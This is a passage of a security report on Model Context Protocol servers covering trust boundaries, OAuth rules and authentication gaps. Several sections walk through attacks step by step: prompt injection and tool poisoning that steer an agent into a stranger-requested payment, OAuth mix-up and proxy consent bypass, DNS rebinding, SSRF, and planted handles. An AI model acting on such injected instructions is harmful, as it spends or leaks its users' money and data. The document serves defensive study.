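# The security of Model Context Protocol servers: trust boundaries, authorisation gaps and credentials held in browsers

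## What is an MCP server, and who has to trust whom?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, describes it as the de facto standard. An AI agent can use MCP to read a mailbox, change a file in a code repository, query a database or start a payment. An MCP server is the program that the AI application connects to. It offers tools, data or prompt templates and carries out the requests it receives.

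Adoption has been fast. When they announced the revision of 28 July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Jones (2026), in *MCP is Growing Up*, had put the figure at 97 million in March. Automated builds download the same library repeatedly, so downloads are a poor guide to the number of people involved. Tool calls are a better guide, and those made through OpenAI had reached 98 times their January level by August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). Claude's directory lists over 950 servers, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that millions of people use them each day.

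### How text becomes an action

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can write "I have paid the invoice" without any money moving. Another program has to read the text and act on it. In MCP, that program is the host, which is the AI application the user runs, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. The host gives the model a list of available tools. To use one, the model produces structured text that names the tool and fills in its arguments. Nothing has happened outside the host yet, and the host can still discard the text or ask the user about it.

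In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with that server. Servers can offer tools (functions for the model to call), resources (data for the user or the model to read) and prompts (ready-made message templates for the user).

For example, an agent might help the owner of a small firm with invoices and software. Its host runs three clients, which connect to a mail server, a code-repository server and a payment server. The mail server here is an MCP server with tools for searching and sending mail, while the mailbox stays with the firm's mail provider. Similarly, the payment server is an MCP server that connects to a payment company.

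The exchange begins when the client asks the mail server for its tools with a `tools/list` request. The reply gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. One entry might be `find_messages`, with the description "Search the owner's mailbox". The host places these entries in the model's context, the body of text the model reads before it answers. The owner then asks whether any invoices have come in. The model picks `find_messages` and supplies a search term. The client wraps this choice in JSON-RPC, a simple format in which one program asks another to run a named function, and sends it. Over the web, and without some routine headers, the message looks like this:

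```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mail.example.com
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: find_messages
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Authorization: Bearer <access token>

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_messages",
    "arguments": { "query": "invoice", "unread": true },
    "_meta": { ... }
  }
}
```

Every request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in its `_meta` field, because the July revision removed the opening handshake and the sessions of earlier versions. The server runs the search and returns a result with the same `id`, and the host adds the result's text to the context. The model reads it and either answers the owner or produces another call. A server can also reply that it needs more input. For example, the payment server might need the owner to confirm an amount, and the client then repeats the request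 with the answer attached.

The model chooses a tool by reading its description. Shen and colleagues point out that this description is free text that the protocol does not validate, and that whoever controls any text the model reads can influence what the agent does. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in the description (tool poisoning) or in the data that a tool returns.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that a human SHOULD always be able to deny a call. In the specification, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, while MUST marks an absolute requirement.

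### Local and remote servers

The word "server" covers two different arrangements. In the one that Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines, the client starts the server as a subprocess on the user's own computer and exchanges messages with it over the subprocess's standard input and output streams. The operating system normally gives the subprocess the same permissions as the user who started it. If the firm's owner installs a repository server to work on one project folder, that server can usually read the rest of the home directory too, including any keys stored there. The maintainers' guidance, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, therefore advises clients to warn users about this and to run local servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment with access only to what the user has granted.

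A remote server runs as an independent process and can handle many clients over HTTP, the protocol of the web, under rules set out in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026). It has no direct access to the user's files, but its operator can see everything the client sends, and the user cannot inspect what happens inside. The host receives only the structured reply, as *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) notes, so a compromised server can follow the message format and still steer the agent. The operator also has to guard against strangers. The security company PortSwigger stresses in *MCP server vulnerabilities* that an MCP server is a web API and accepts requests from any program that can send them, so an attacker can call it without an AI model.

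*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) reports a warning from a practitioner named Traub that the shared word "server" leads people to misjudge privileges and exposure. The warning is fair, because someone who hears "server" may picture a remote machine and overlook that installing it gave a stranger's code free access to a laptop.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) divides deployments more finely, into three cases. The client and server run on the same machine, the client uses a hosted server that serves a single customer, or many customers share a server that has to keep their data apart. The paper adds that the risk also depends on who wrote the code and which resources the server can reach. The two transports do not correspond exactly to these cases, since a server on the user's own machine can also listen for HTTP requests, which exposes it to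 the user's browser.

### Whose authority a call carries

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. Both rely on credentials, which are anything that proves a right to act. A password is a secret that a person types. After login, a website usually stores a session cookie in the browser, which sends it back with later requests so that the person doesn't have to log in again. An API key is a long-lived string that a service issues to a program.

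OAuth is the standard that lets a user give one program access to another service without giving the program a password. An authorization server asks for the user's consent and issues a short-lived access token, which the program sends with each request. The server may also issue a longer-lived refresh token, which the program uses to get new access tokens. Each access token should have an audience, the one service that should accept it.

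All of these usually work for whoever holds a copy, and engineers call a token with this property a bearer token. The owner of a signing key instead keeps it private and sends only signatures made with it, which others accept as the owner's approval. A thief who copies the key can also produce valid signatures.

The model needs none of these in order to propose a call. It has no account and no legal or technical standing of its own. A call takes its force from credentials and permissions that other parts of the system hold, and the three servers in the example show how much these can differ:

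- The client attaches an access token to every request to the mail server, because the owner granted the agent access to the mailbox. The mail server acts for the owner, within whatever limits the token sets.
- The repository server runs locally, under the owner's account on the computer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) directs such servers to take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings the operating system passes to a program at its start. This one finds a token for the code-hosting service there.
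- The payment server holds an API key that the payment company issued to its operator. Every caller the server accepts spends money under that key. The payment company sees a valid key each time and cannot tell which caller, or which sentence in a conversation, lay behind the payment.

*MCP-DPT* (2026), a study of where defences belong in MCP systems, places the host between the model's output and real-world tool execution. If the host forwards every proposed call, the model can in effect use all the authority in the list above. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a related mistake among server developers, who write overly permissive tools, assuming the model will use them correctly. A model's trained refusals are a weak substitute for access control, since attackers can persuade the model to comply, it can misjudge a case, and the host's operator can replace it with a less careful model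 at short notice.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this kind of problem its name. It describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler stored in a system directory called SYSX, and they could name a file where it would write debugging output. The engineers also wanted the compiler to record statistics on the use of language features in a SYSX file, so they gave it permission to write to that directory. The company kept its billing information there too. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

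Hardy looked for the faulty code but found none. The compiler could not refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. A special check for the billing file would not have helped for long, since SYSX held other sensitive files and would get more. The code had been correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when the engineers added the licence. By then the system's rules for opening a file needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

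Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its licence, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's own remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and would not have had one.

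An agent is open to the same accident. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces a path from an inbox to a payment, which fits the small firm with little change. The owner asks for a summary of recent invoices, and the mail server returns, among other messages, one from a stranger requesting payment to a new account. The model treats the request as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection, and produces a call to the payment server. In the published version, the agent delegates this step to a second agent for finance without passing on the restriction that the task was read-only. In both versions, the payment server receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate its caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email caused the call.

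The same work lists three differences from the operating-system case. The agent's decisions depend on the wording of its context and vary from run to run. Authority passes through a chain of people, companies, agents and services. And the hostile request comes inside a document or a tool's reply, whereas Hardy's user had to type a file name into the compiler's own command. The first difference is probably the most awkward for a defender, because nobody can list every sentence that might change a model's decision, while Tymshare's engineers could at least have examined every place where the compiler wrote a file.

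Researchers define "confused deputy" differently, and the definition affects which defence looks sufficient. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it strictly. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of party and resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when (user, target) is not in R, (agent, target) is in R, and the agent uses its own permission to serve the user. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent has access to the personnel database. This is close to Hardy's accident, and the system can stop it with a known check, comparing the request with the permissions of the person who made it.

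That check does not help with the invoice, because the owner is entitled to make payments, so the pair (owner, payment account) is in R and the call goes through. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a wider definition that covers this case, in which the agent is authorised but nobody intended the use. The paper distinguishes this problem from token theft, where an attacker copies a credential and uses it from elsewhere, and from over-broad permission, which increases the damage when one component is compromised. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. An access token that expires within minutes limits a thief, but it does not stop an agent from presenting its own fresh token to the correct server for a use nobody intended.

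Capabilities help here as well, though less completely than at Tymshare. *DelegateGuard* (2026) ties each capability to a purpose and narrows it whenever one agent delegates to another. An agent given only a capability for reading invoices would then have none that the payment server accepts. The paper also proves a limit of the method. A monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. For example, permission to email a supplier covers both an honest reply and a reply with the firm's customer list attached, and telling them apart requires inspecting the content.

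Ordinary MCP messages mostly carry names, in Hardy's sense, and leave authorisation to a separate check. For instance, a server that needs to remember a shopping basket between calls returns an identifier that the model repeats later. For servers that authenticate their callers, the tools page of the Model Context Protocol calls this identifier "a name, not a capability". The server should therefore check on every call whether the caller may use that basket. If it doesn't, anyone who learns or guesses the identifier can act on another person's basket, much as the Tymshare user exploited the name of the billing file.

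### Six trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that should not automatically trust each other. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) defines the boundary more precisely as the change in security assumptions between the two sides, and the interface as the place where data or requests cross it. Two programs can therefore use exactly the same message format but be built on different assumptions about which of them checks the contents.

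*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks the parties in an MCP system by how much they should be trusted. The user trusts the host most, and the host trusts its clients. Servers deserve conditional trust, and the outside services behind them deserve none. This ranking is sound as an ideal, but hosts are less strict in practice. According to *TrustShiftProbe*, they add servers' replies to the model's context as trusted input by default.

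| Boundary | What crosses it | Who could abuse it | Which check belongs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and host | The user's instructions and approvals; the host's reports and requests for consent | Someone who persuades the user to install a harmful server or to approve a call unread | The host shows the exact command or tool arguments and waits for approval before sensitive operations |
| Host and model | The assembled context; the model's text, including proposed calls | Anyone whose text reaches the context | Code outside the model compares each proposed call with the user's task and permissions |
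| Client and server | Tool descriptions, arguments, results and the access token | A stranger who calls the server directly; a dishonest or compromised server | The server verifies the token, its audience and the inputs; the client validates results and treats claims about a tool's behaviour with suspicion |
| Server and upstream service | Requests under the server's own key or under a token for that service | A caller who borrows the server's wider rights; a thief with a token for some other service | The server decides what this caller may do and uses a separate credential for the upstream service |
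| Server and server, through the shared context | Text from one server's results, which the model turns into arguments for another server's tools | The operator of any connected server; an outsider whose text a server delivers | The host limits which data may flow into which tools and asks the user about risky combinations |
| Browser and local server | HTTP requests from web pages to a program on the user's computer | Any website the user visits | The server rejects requests from unknown sites, listens only to its own machine and demands authentication |

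The checks between client and server, and between server and upstream service, are familiar from ordinary web security, and the specification makes several of them mandatory. According to the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules, a server that uses the protocol's authorisation scheme MUST verify that a token names it as the audience, and MUST NOT accept or pass on any other token. The protocol gives clients less support in deciding whether to trust a server. Shen and colleagues observe that it has no mandatory cryptographic identity for servers, so a client knows a server only by its web address or its location on disk. Under the specification, clients are to distrust a tool's annotations (a server's own statements about how the tool behaves) unless they come from a trusted server, but each host has to work out which servers to trust.

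The browser row matters because an attacker can use DNS rebinding to reach a local MCP server through a web page. Browsers normally stop a page from reading from programs on the visitor's machine. In DNS rebinding, the page loads from the attacker's server, and the attacker then changes the domain's address record to point to the visitor's own computer. The browser treats the local MCP server as the original site and sends it the page's requests, naming the site in the `Origin` header. Under MCP's HTTP transport rules, servers MUST validate that header. The rules recommend, but don't require, that servers listen only on the local machine and authenticate every connection.

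The boundary inside the context is the hardest to defend. Under MCP's architecture, the full conversation stays with the host and no server should be able to see into another, so the mail server cannot read the firm's code. But the model reads the output of all three servers as one sequence of text, and a line from the mail server can shape a call to the payment server. *From Models to Services* (2026) identifies three levels of privilege within a context: the developer's instructions, then the user's, then content from third parties. It finds that nothing in current models enforces this order, because all three reach the model as tokens in the same sequence. Developers can train a model to respect the order, which makes a breach less likely but does not rule it out. The host can enforce a rule only before text enters the context or after the model proposes a call.

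Even tool names can collide there. The mail server and the repository server might both offer a tool called `search`, so the specification advises clients to add a prefix for each server. It also advises against using the server's self-declared name as the prefix, because that name isn't guaranteed to be unique.

The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets out principles of user consent, data privacy and tool safety, but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A message format cannot be used to check whether a person read the dialog before clicking. The principles say that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but this "must" is in lower case, and by the specification's convention only capitalised keywords bind an implementer. Authorisation is also optional, so a server can accept calls from anyone who reaches it and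 still conform to the protocol.

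## How should an MCP server check who is calling?

An MCP server that checks its callers over HTTP uses OAuth. The server refuses any request without an access token and points the client to an authorization server. The user logs in there and consents, the client collects a token, and the MCP server checks that token on every later request. Most of the rules guard against an honest program sending a valid code or token to the wrong party.

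### What the specification makes mandatory

Under the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules of 28 July 2026, authorisation as a whole is still OPTIONAL. Implementations that use HTTP SHOULD follow the scheme, while local servers that communicate over standard input and output SHOULD NOT. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) incorrectly reported in June that the coming revision "mandates OAuth 2.1".

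The authorization scheme is optional, but its rules are strict for developers who adopt it. The authorization server MUST implement OAuth 2.1, the client MUST use PKCE and the MCP server MUST check each token's audience. A developer who leaves the scheme out breaks none of these rules, so a firm choosing a hosted server cannot treat support for the July revision as evidence that the server authenticates anyone.

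### The refused first request

The small firm's repository server has so far run on the owner's laptop. Suppose the owner replaces it with a hosted version at `repo.example.com`, which connects to the firm's code-hosting service. The client has no token for it and no record of where to get one, so it sends its first request without. The server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
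  resource_metadata="https://repo.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="repo:read"
```

The `scope` value names the permission the client will need. The address leads to a public document, the protected resource metadata, that lists the authorization servers the MCP server relies on. If the refusal contains no address, the client tries fixed locations on the MCP server's domain. The client then fetches a second document from the authorization server, here `auth.example.com`, to get the addresses for consent and for collecting tokens.

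Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to check that the `issuer` in this second document, which identifies the authorization server, matches the identifier the client used to build the document's address. If a document from `attacker.example` gives `honest.example` as its issuer, the client MUST reject it. A later check relies on the `issuer` value.

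*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) points out that the client never has to guess an authorization server this way. But the MCP server supplies the addresses, so a dishonest one can supply harmful addresses. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes a server whose refusal points to `169.254.169.254`, an internal address where machines in many clouds can read their own credentials. A client running in such a cloud would fetch the credentials and might reveal them in an error message. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes someone else's machine send a request the attacker could not send. Clients that run on servers MUST consider the risk. The guidance recommends that they require HTTPS, block private network addresses and apply the same checks to every redirect.

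### How the client identifies itself

The authorization server needs to know which program is asking and to which addresses it may send the answer. It looks both up under a client ID. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets an order of preference among the ways to get one:

1. Pre-registration. Someone has already arranged an ID with this authorization server, and the client uses it.
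2. A client ID metadata document. The ID is itself a web address, such as `https://assistant.example/client.json`. The authorization server fetches the document there, reads the client's name and permitted redirect addresses, and checks that the ID inside matches the address exactly.
3. Dynamic client registration. The client sends its details to the authorization server and receives a new ID at once. The July revision deprecates this method and keeps it only for older authorization servers.

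If none of these works, the client asks the user to type in an ID.

Most MCP clients and servers connect without any prior arrangement, so the choice is usually between the second method and the third. Dissanayaka notes that dynamic registration makes the authorization server store a record for every program that asks, including agents that run once. The program can also register under any name it likes, whereas a metadata document ties the name to control of a web domain. In the Model Context Protocol's proposal for these documents, an authorization server can accept every client or only those from domains it trusts.

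The metadata document identifies a client but doesn't prove which program is running. A desktop application usually receives its answer at a `localhost` address, a port on the user's own computer. Any other program on that computer can present the application's public ID and listen on such a port. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, metadata documents cannot prevent this on their own. The authorization server MUST therefore show the hostname of the redirect address during consent, and SHOULD add a warning when all the addresses are local. A legitimate desktop application triggers the same warning, so the user learns little from it. A client that runs on its maker's servers can give stronger proof of its identity by publishing a public key in the document and signing its token requests.

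### Consent, the code and PKCE

The client now opens the owner's browser at the authorization server. Without the encoding that web addresses need, the request looks like this:

```text
https://auth.example.com/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://assistant.example/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  &scope=repo:read
  &resource=https://repo.example.com/mcp
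  &state=<random value>
  &code_challenge=<challenge>
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

The owner logs in, reads which client is requesting which permissions, and approves. The authorization server redirects the browser to the `redirect_uri` with an authorization code. The client then exchanges this code for a token in a separate request sent directly to the authorization server. The owner's password never reaches the client or the MCP server.

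The code passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. PKCE makes an intercepted code useless. Before opening the browser, the client generates a long random secret, the verifier, and computes

challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(verifier))

SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit value, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a random input from that value. BASE64URL writes the value in characters that are safe in a web address. The authorization server stores the resulting challenge with the code. To redeem the code, the client has to send the verifier, which the server hashes and compares with the stored challenge. A program that has seen both the code and the challenge still cannot produce the verifier.

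OAuth also has a "plain" method, in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so anyone who reads the first request can redeem the code. MCP clients MUST use the hashed method, S256, whenever they technically can, and MUST refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata lists no PKCE methods.

The authorization server MUST compare the redirect address with the registered ones exactly, with no wildcards. If it accepted any address, an attacker could send the owner a link that begins at the genuine login page and ends at a phishing site, perhaps one that imitates the page the owner has just left. This attack is called open redirection. The client SHOULD also check that the `state` value comes back unchanged and discard any response that does not match a request it made.

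### The mix-up attack

PKCE doesn't help in a mix-up attack, because the client itself sends the verifier to the attacker. Suppose the owner also connects a diagram server whose dishonest operator runs an authorization server at `auth.diagrams.example`.

1. The client opens the browser at `auth.diagrams.example`, as the diagram server's metadata directs.
2. That server redirects the browser to `auth.example.com`, which guards the firm's code. It copies the client's ID, redirect address and challenge into the new request, but asks for access to the repositories.
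3. The owner sees a genuine consent page and approves.
4. `auth.example.com` sends a code to the client's usual redirect address.
5. The client is still completing the login it began with the diagram server, so it sends the code and the verifier to `auth.diagrams.example`.
6. The attacker redeems both at `auth.example.com` and receives a token for the firm's repositories.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in their May 2026 release candidate announcement that this class of attack is more common in MCP because one client deals with many servers. Metadata documents may make the second step slightly easier, since a client has the same public ID everywhere.

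To defend against this, the client records the authorization server's issuer before it opens the browser, then compares it with the identifier, `iss`, that the authorization server includes in the response carrying the code. The two strings must match character for character. In the example, the client has recorded `auth.diagrams.example` but receives `auth.example.com`, so it stops before sending the code anywhere.

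| Did the authorization server announce that it sends `iss`? | Is `iss` in the response? | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Proceed |

Clients must validate an issuer whenever one is present, but authorization servers only SHOULD send one. The last row therefore leaves a gap. In the example, the client relies on an announcement from the attacker's authorization server, which can omit it. Whether the client notices the attack then depends on the honest server including `iss`. The maintainers expect to require servers to include `iss` in a future revision. The client's check is already mandatory. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) lists it as a requirement of the July revision, yet advises readers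 to adopt it "ahead of it becoming mandatory".

Clients also have to store credentials received through registration under the name of the authorization server that issued them. If an MCP server switches to a different authorization server, the client MUST NOT send the old credentials to the new one. Otherwise a malicious MCP server could collect them by changing one line of its metadata.

### The audience check

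The client repeats its first request with the token in the `Authorization` header and attaches the token to every later request. It MUST NOT put the token in the web address, where many programs would log it. The repository server rejects a token that has expired or that another authorization server issued. It also has to check that the token names the repository server as its audience.

Without that last check, the attack would not require a mix-up. The diagram server's metadata could truthfully name `auth.example.com` as its authorization server, and the owner could knowingly consent to the client using the diagram server. If the resulting token had no audience, the diagram server's operator could take it from the client's next request and present it to the repository server. Dissanayaka calls this audience confusion and ranks it as the most common exploit in production.

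The `resource` parameter prevents a token issued for one MCP server from being used at another. The client MUST name the intended server both when it asks for consent and when it redeems the code, and the authorization server writes that name into the token as its audience. The repository server can then reject a token issued for the diagram server, provided that it checks the token's audience. Some authorization servers don't support the parameter, but clients have to send it anyway. An MCP server that receives a token without an audience has to verify by some other means that the token was meant for it, or reject the token.

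The repository server is also a client, because it has to call the code-hosting service's API to read a file. For these calls, it has to obtain a separate token from the code-hosting service's authorization server. The specification forbids token passthrough, in which the server accepts a token for that API from the MCP client and forwards it. A thief with a stolen code-hosting token could extract data through a server that did this. The code-hosting service's logs would attribute the calls to the wrong party, and limits that the service ties to a token's audience would not work as intended.

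### The proxy as confused deputy

Separate tokens require a second login behind the first, which can itself create a confused deputy. Suppose the code-hosting service doesn't let programs register automatically, so the repository server's operator has registered by hand and uses one fixed client ID for all users. The repository server acts as an authorization server for its own clients and allows dynamic registration. After the owner's first approval, the code-hosting service sets a cookie in the owner's browser and skips the consent page from then on.

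An attacker registers a client with the repository server, gives `attacker.example` as the redirect address, and sends the owner a link that starts a login for this client. When the owner clicks the link, the browser sends the code-hosting service the repository server's usual ID and the cookie, and the service returns a code without prompting the owner. The repository server exchanges this code for its upstream token, then issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's registered redirect address. The attacker redeems that second code and can read the firm's repositories as the owner.

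None of the earlier checks stops this attack. PKCE fails because the attacker started the login and chose the verifier. The redirect address matches the registered one exactly, and the token's audience is correct. The fault is that the cookie records the owner's trust in the repository server, while the code-hosting service has no record of the client behind that server, so one name covers two sources of authority, as with Hardy's compiler.

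The maintainers' remedy is to have the proxy itself ask the user for consent. It MUST keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before forwarding a login. For a new client, it has to show its own consent page with the client's name, the requested permissions and the redirect address. Other sites must not be able to embed this page, since an attacker could lay a harmless-looking button over the real one. The proxy ties a login to a browser with a `state` cookie, which it may set only after the user has approved. If it sets the cookie earlier, an attacker can build a link that bypasses the consent page.

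The guidance describes this attack as using dynamic registration, but an attacker can publish a metadata document as easily as register a client. Proxies will therefore still need consent for each client after dynamic registration is removed.

### What a valid token leaves open

A token also has scopes, and the client should request only those the server named when it refused the first request. If the agent later tries to change a file with a read-only token, the server returns status 403 and names the missing scope. The client then sends the owner back to the authorisation server to approve it, a process called step-up authorisation. The client requests the old scopes together with the new one to avoid losing any. An agent's permissions therefore grow over a long task and do not shrink until somebody revokes them or the grant expires.

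Step-up works well if a person considers each request. Dissanayaka describes it as a procedure designed for human clicks and now stretched to cover an autonomous caller. OAuth records consent once, and the agent may then use that consent to make hundreds of calls the owner never pictured. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* similarly complains that the July changes improve how a client authenticates to a server, but leave the agent's own identity, authorisation of individual requests, delegation between agents, and audit to whoever runs the system. Tigera sells security products, but the specification supports this claim. The payment prompted by a stranger's email, for example, could still go through under all of these rules.

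### How the rules developed

MCP had no authorisation framework when it appeared in November 2024, and developers devised their own. Each later revision closed a gap in the previous one.

The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth 2.1. In its worked example, the MCP server was also the authorization server, though the specification allowed the two to be separate (Model Context Protocol, 2025). This left every server author to write login pages and issue tokens, which is hard to do safely. In June 2025 the maintainers classified MCP servers as resource servers, which accept tokens but do not issue them, and made the `resource` parameter compulsory. Authorisation was OPTIONAL in that revision and has remained so (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

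The November 2025 revision added client ID metadata documents as a recommended way to register, according to the Model Context Protocol's changelog (2025). Dissanayaka dates the requirement to use S256 to the same revision. In July 2026 the maintainers added the issuer check and deprecated dynamic registration. A future version will remove dynamic registration, according to the Model Context Protocol's release announcement, and the project's policy guarantees at least twelve months between deprecation and removal.

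In practice, old servers keep running, and one from the spring of 2025 may accept any token from the right authorization server, because nobody had yet told its developer to check the token's audience. A current client can connect to it by agreeing on the older protocol version, and nothing in the exchange alerts the user.

### State without sessions

The July revision also removed sessions. Previously, a server could issue a session ID at the opening handshake, and the client repeated it in a header on each later request. The server used the ID to look up, for example, which browser window or shopping basket belonged to the conversation.

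*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that led to the removal of sessions, argues that a session had no consistent meaning across clients. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, most desktop applications kept one from launch until exit, and web clients typically opened one per page load. A shopping basket stored in the session could therefore be lost before the next call in one client and shared between unrelated conversations in another. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that when conversations share a session, instructions from one can influence the other. The maintainers also had operational reasons for removing sessions. Without them, any copy of a server can answer any request, and an application with many subagents can fetch each server's tool list once instead of once per subagent.

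Sessions had also been a security problem. Alexander reports that the official Python development kit matched requests to sessions by ID alone, without checking that the caller was the person who had opened the session. Any logged-in user who obtained someone else's session ID could take over the session. The security guidance already prohibited using sessions for authentication. To see how much would break, Alexander surveyed 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers, using a language model to classify the code. The model found no application use of the session ID in 90.0% of them, application data held in the session in 2.5%, and authentication data held there in 0.5%. It may have misjudged some cases, and the last group amounts to about five servers, but a careless migration would do the most harm in that group.

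Instead of sessions, servers use handles, such as the basket identifier mentioned earlier. The repository server already does this. When the agent opens a pull request (a proposal to change code), it gets back a number that it uses to read, update or merge the proposal. Alexander's rule for handles is "Possession is not authorization", so the server has to check the number against the caller's token each time.

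A server without authentication can't apply this rule. It can check only whether the caller has a handle, so its handles work as bearer tokens. Alexander advises such servers to generate handles with at least 128 bits of secure randomness and to let them expire. This advice isn't binding, because the protocol has no concept of a handle.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, objects that handles are visible in the conversation, where an attacker can use prompt injection to read or plant them. Kale's conclusion that such a handle is a valid credential is correct for servers without authentication. It is overstated for other servers, because an attacker who reads a handle also needs a token for the same account. The objection about planted handles is stronger. An attacker could open a pull request, share it with the account's owner and get the agent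 to post confidential notes there. The server would check the owner's token, find that the owner has access, and accept the notes. This is another confused deputy attack, and it worked equally well with sessions.

### State that the client carries

Some tool calls stop halfway to ask the user something. Since the server no longer keeps a connection open, it can pack its intermediate state into a `requestState` field, which the client returns along with the user's answer. In the maintainers' announcement of the release candidate, a server asks "Delete 3 files?" and attaches a string of apparently random characters. The string is only encoded, and it decodes to this:

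```json
{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}
```

A client could replace the list with three other files after the user has agreed. The example is meant to show the format, but a developer who copies it will have this vulnerability. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis for the security company Akamai, note that the specification warns developers to verify the integrity of such state but doesn't prescribe a method. A server can append a keyed checksum that only it can compute. The checksum should also cover the user's identity and an expiry time, because otherwise a client could return another user's state, or its own old state, with a valid checksum.

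The same caution applies to the `_meta` field of each request, because a client can add its own unsigned entries, such as `"tenant": "admin"`. If a server uses these entries to decide access, callers can choose their own permissions. The server should base access on the verified token instead.

The revision shifts more of the job of building security boundaries to developers. Zavodchik and colleagues conclude that it shifts the job entirely, but that is too strong, because the revision also tightened the requirements on clients, and careful developers could never rely on sessions for access control. They are right that the new mistakes are easy to make, because developers now have to decide where to keep state and how to protect it, whereas keeping it on the server used to be the default.

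### Headers that repeat the message

Each HTTP request now names its method and tool twice, in the message body and in the headers `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. The maintainers added the headers so that ordinary network equipment could direct and limit traffic without parsing every body. A client could exploit this duplication to get a harmful request past a gateway, by writing `tools/list` in the header and putting a `tools/call` that deletes a repository in the body.

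Under the Model Context Protocol's transport rules, a server that reads the body MUST therefore reject any request whose headers and body disagree, returning status 400 and a `HeaderMismatch` error. This protects a gateway only if the server behind it complies. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* sensibly advises that a gateway can safely refuse a request on the header alone, but should also read the body before permitting a sensitive operation. Older servers are not required to compare headers with the body, so requests in an older protocol version need separate treatment. Zuplo, a company that makes gateways, says an intermediary that enforces policy on these headers should reject such requests.

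A server can also mark a tool's parameters, which conforming clients must then copy into headers. If the repository server marks a `region` parameter, a load balancer can use it to pick the nearest data centre. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that if a developer marks a parameter that holds an API key, every proxy and logging system along the route can record the key.

### Interfaces supplied by the server

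The MCP Apps extension lets a server send the host an interactive web page, such as a form or a dashboard, to display inside the AI application. The repository server might show a list of open issues with buttons to close them. The host displays the page in a sandboxed frame, which keeps its code away from the rest of the application. Tools declare their page templates in advance so that the host can review them, and an action the page initiates must pass the same consent and audit steps as any other tool call.

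A stranger can still get a script into the frame through the data it displays. If someone files an issue with a script in its title, and the server inserts the title into the page without neutralising it, the script runs whenever anybody opens the list. This is stored cross-site scripting, an old web flaw that Zavodchik and colleagues expect to recur here. The sandbox stops the script from taking over the host, but the script can still read whatever the page displays and send it elsewhere. It can also display a convincing request for the owner's password. The consent step does not catch this, because the owner types the password into a form without a tool call.

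## How often are those checks missing or broken?

About two in five of the remote MCP servers found on the internet in 2026 accepted callers without any authentication, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026). Servers that did use OAuth often left out at least one check. The paper also reports a flaw in every server tested, but that group was small and unusual.

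### Servers that let anyone in

Zhou and colleagues searched for traces of MCP, such as the header `mcp-session-id` or the text `tools/list`, on FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines by how they respond. The searches returned 28,715 distinct combinations of address and port. A script then sent each one the opening handshake that MCP used at the time and kept those that replied in a valid MCP format, which left 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that 99 were genuine.

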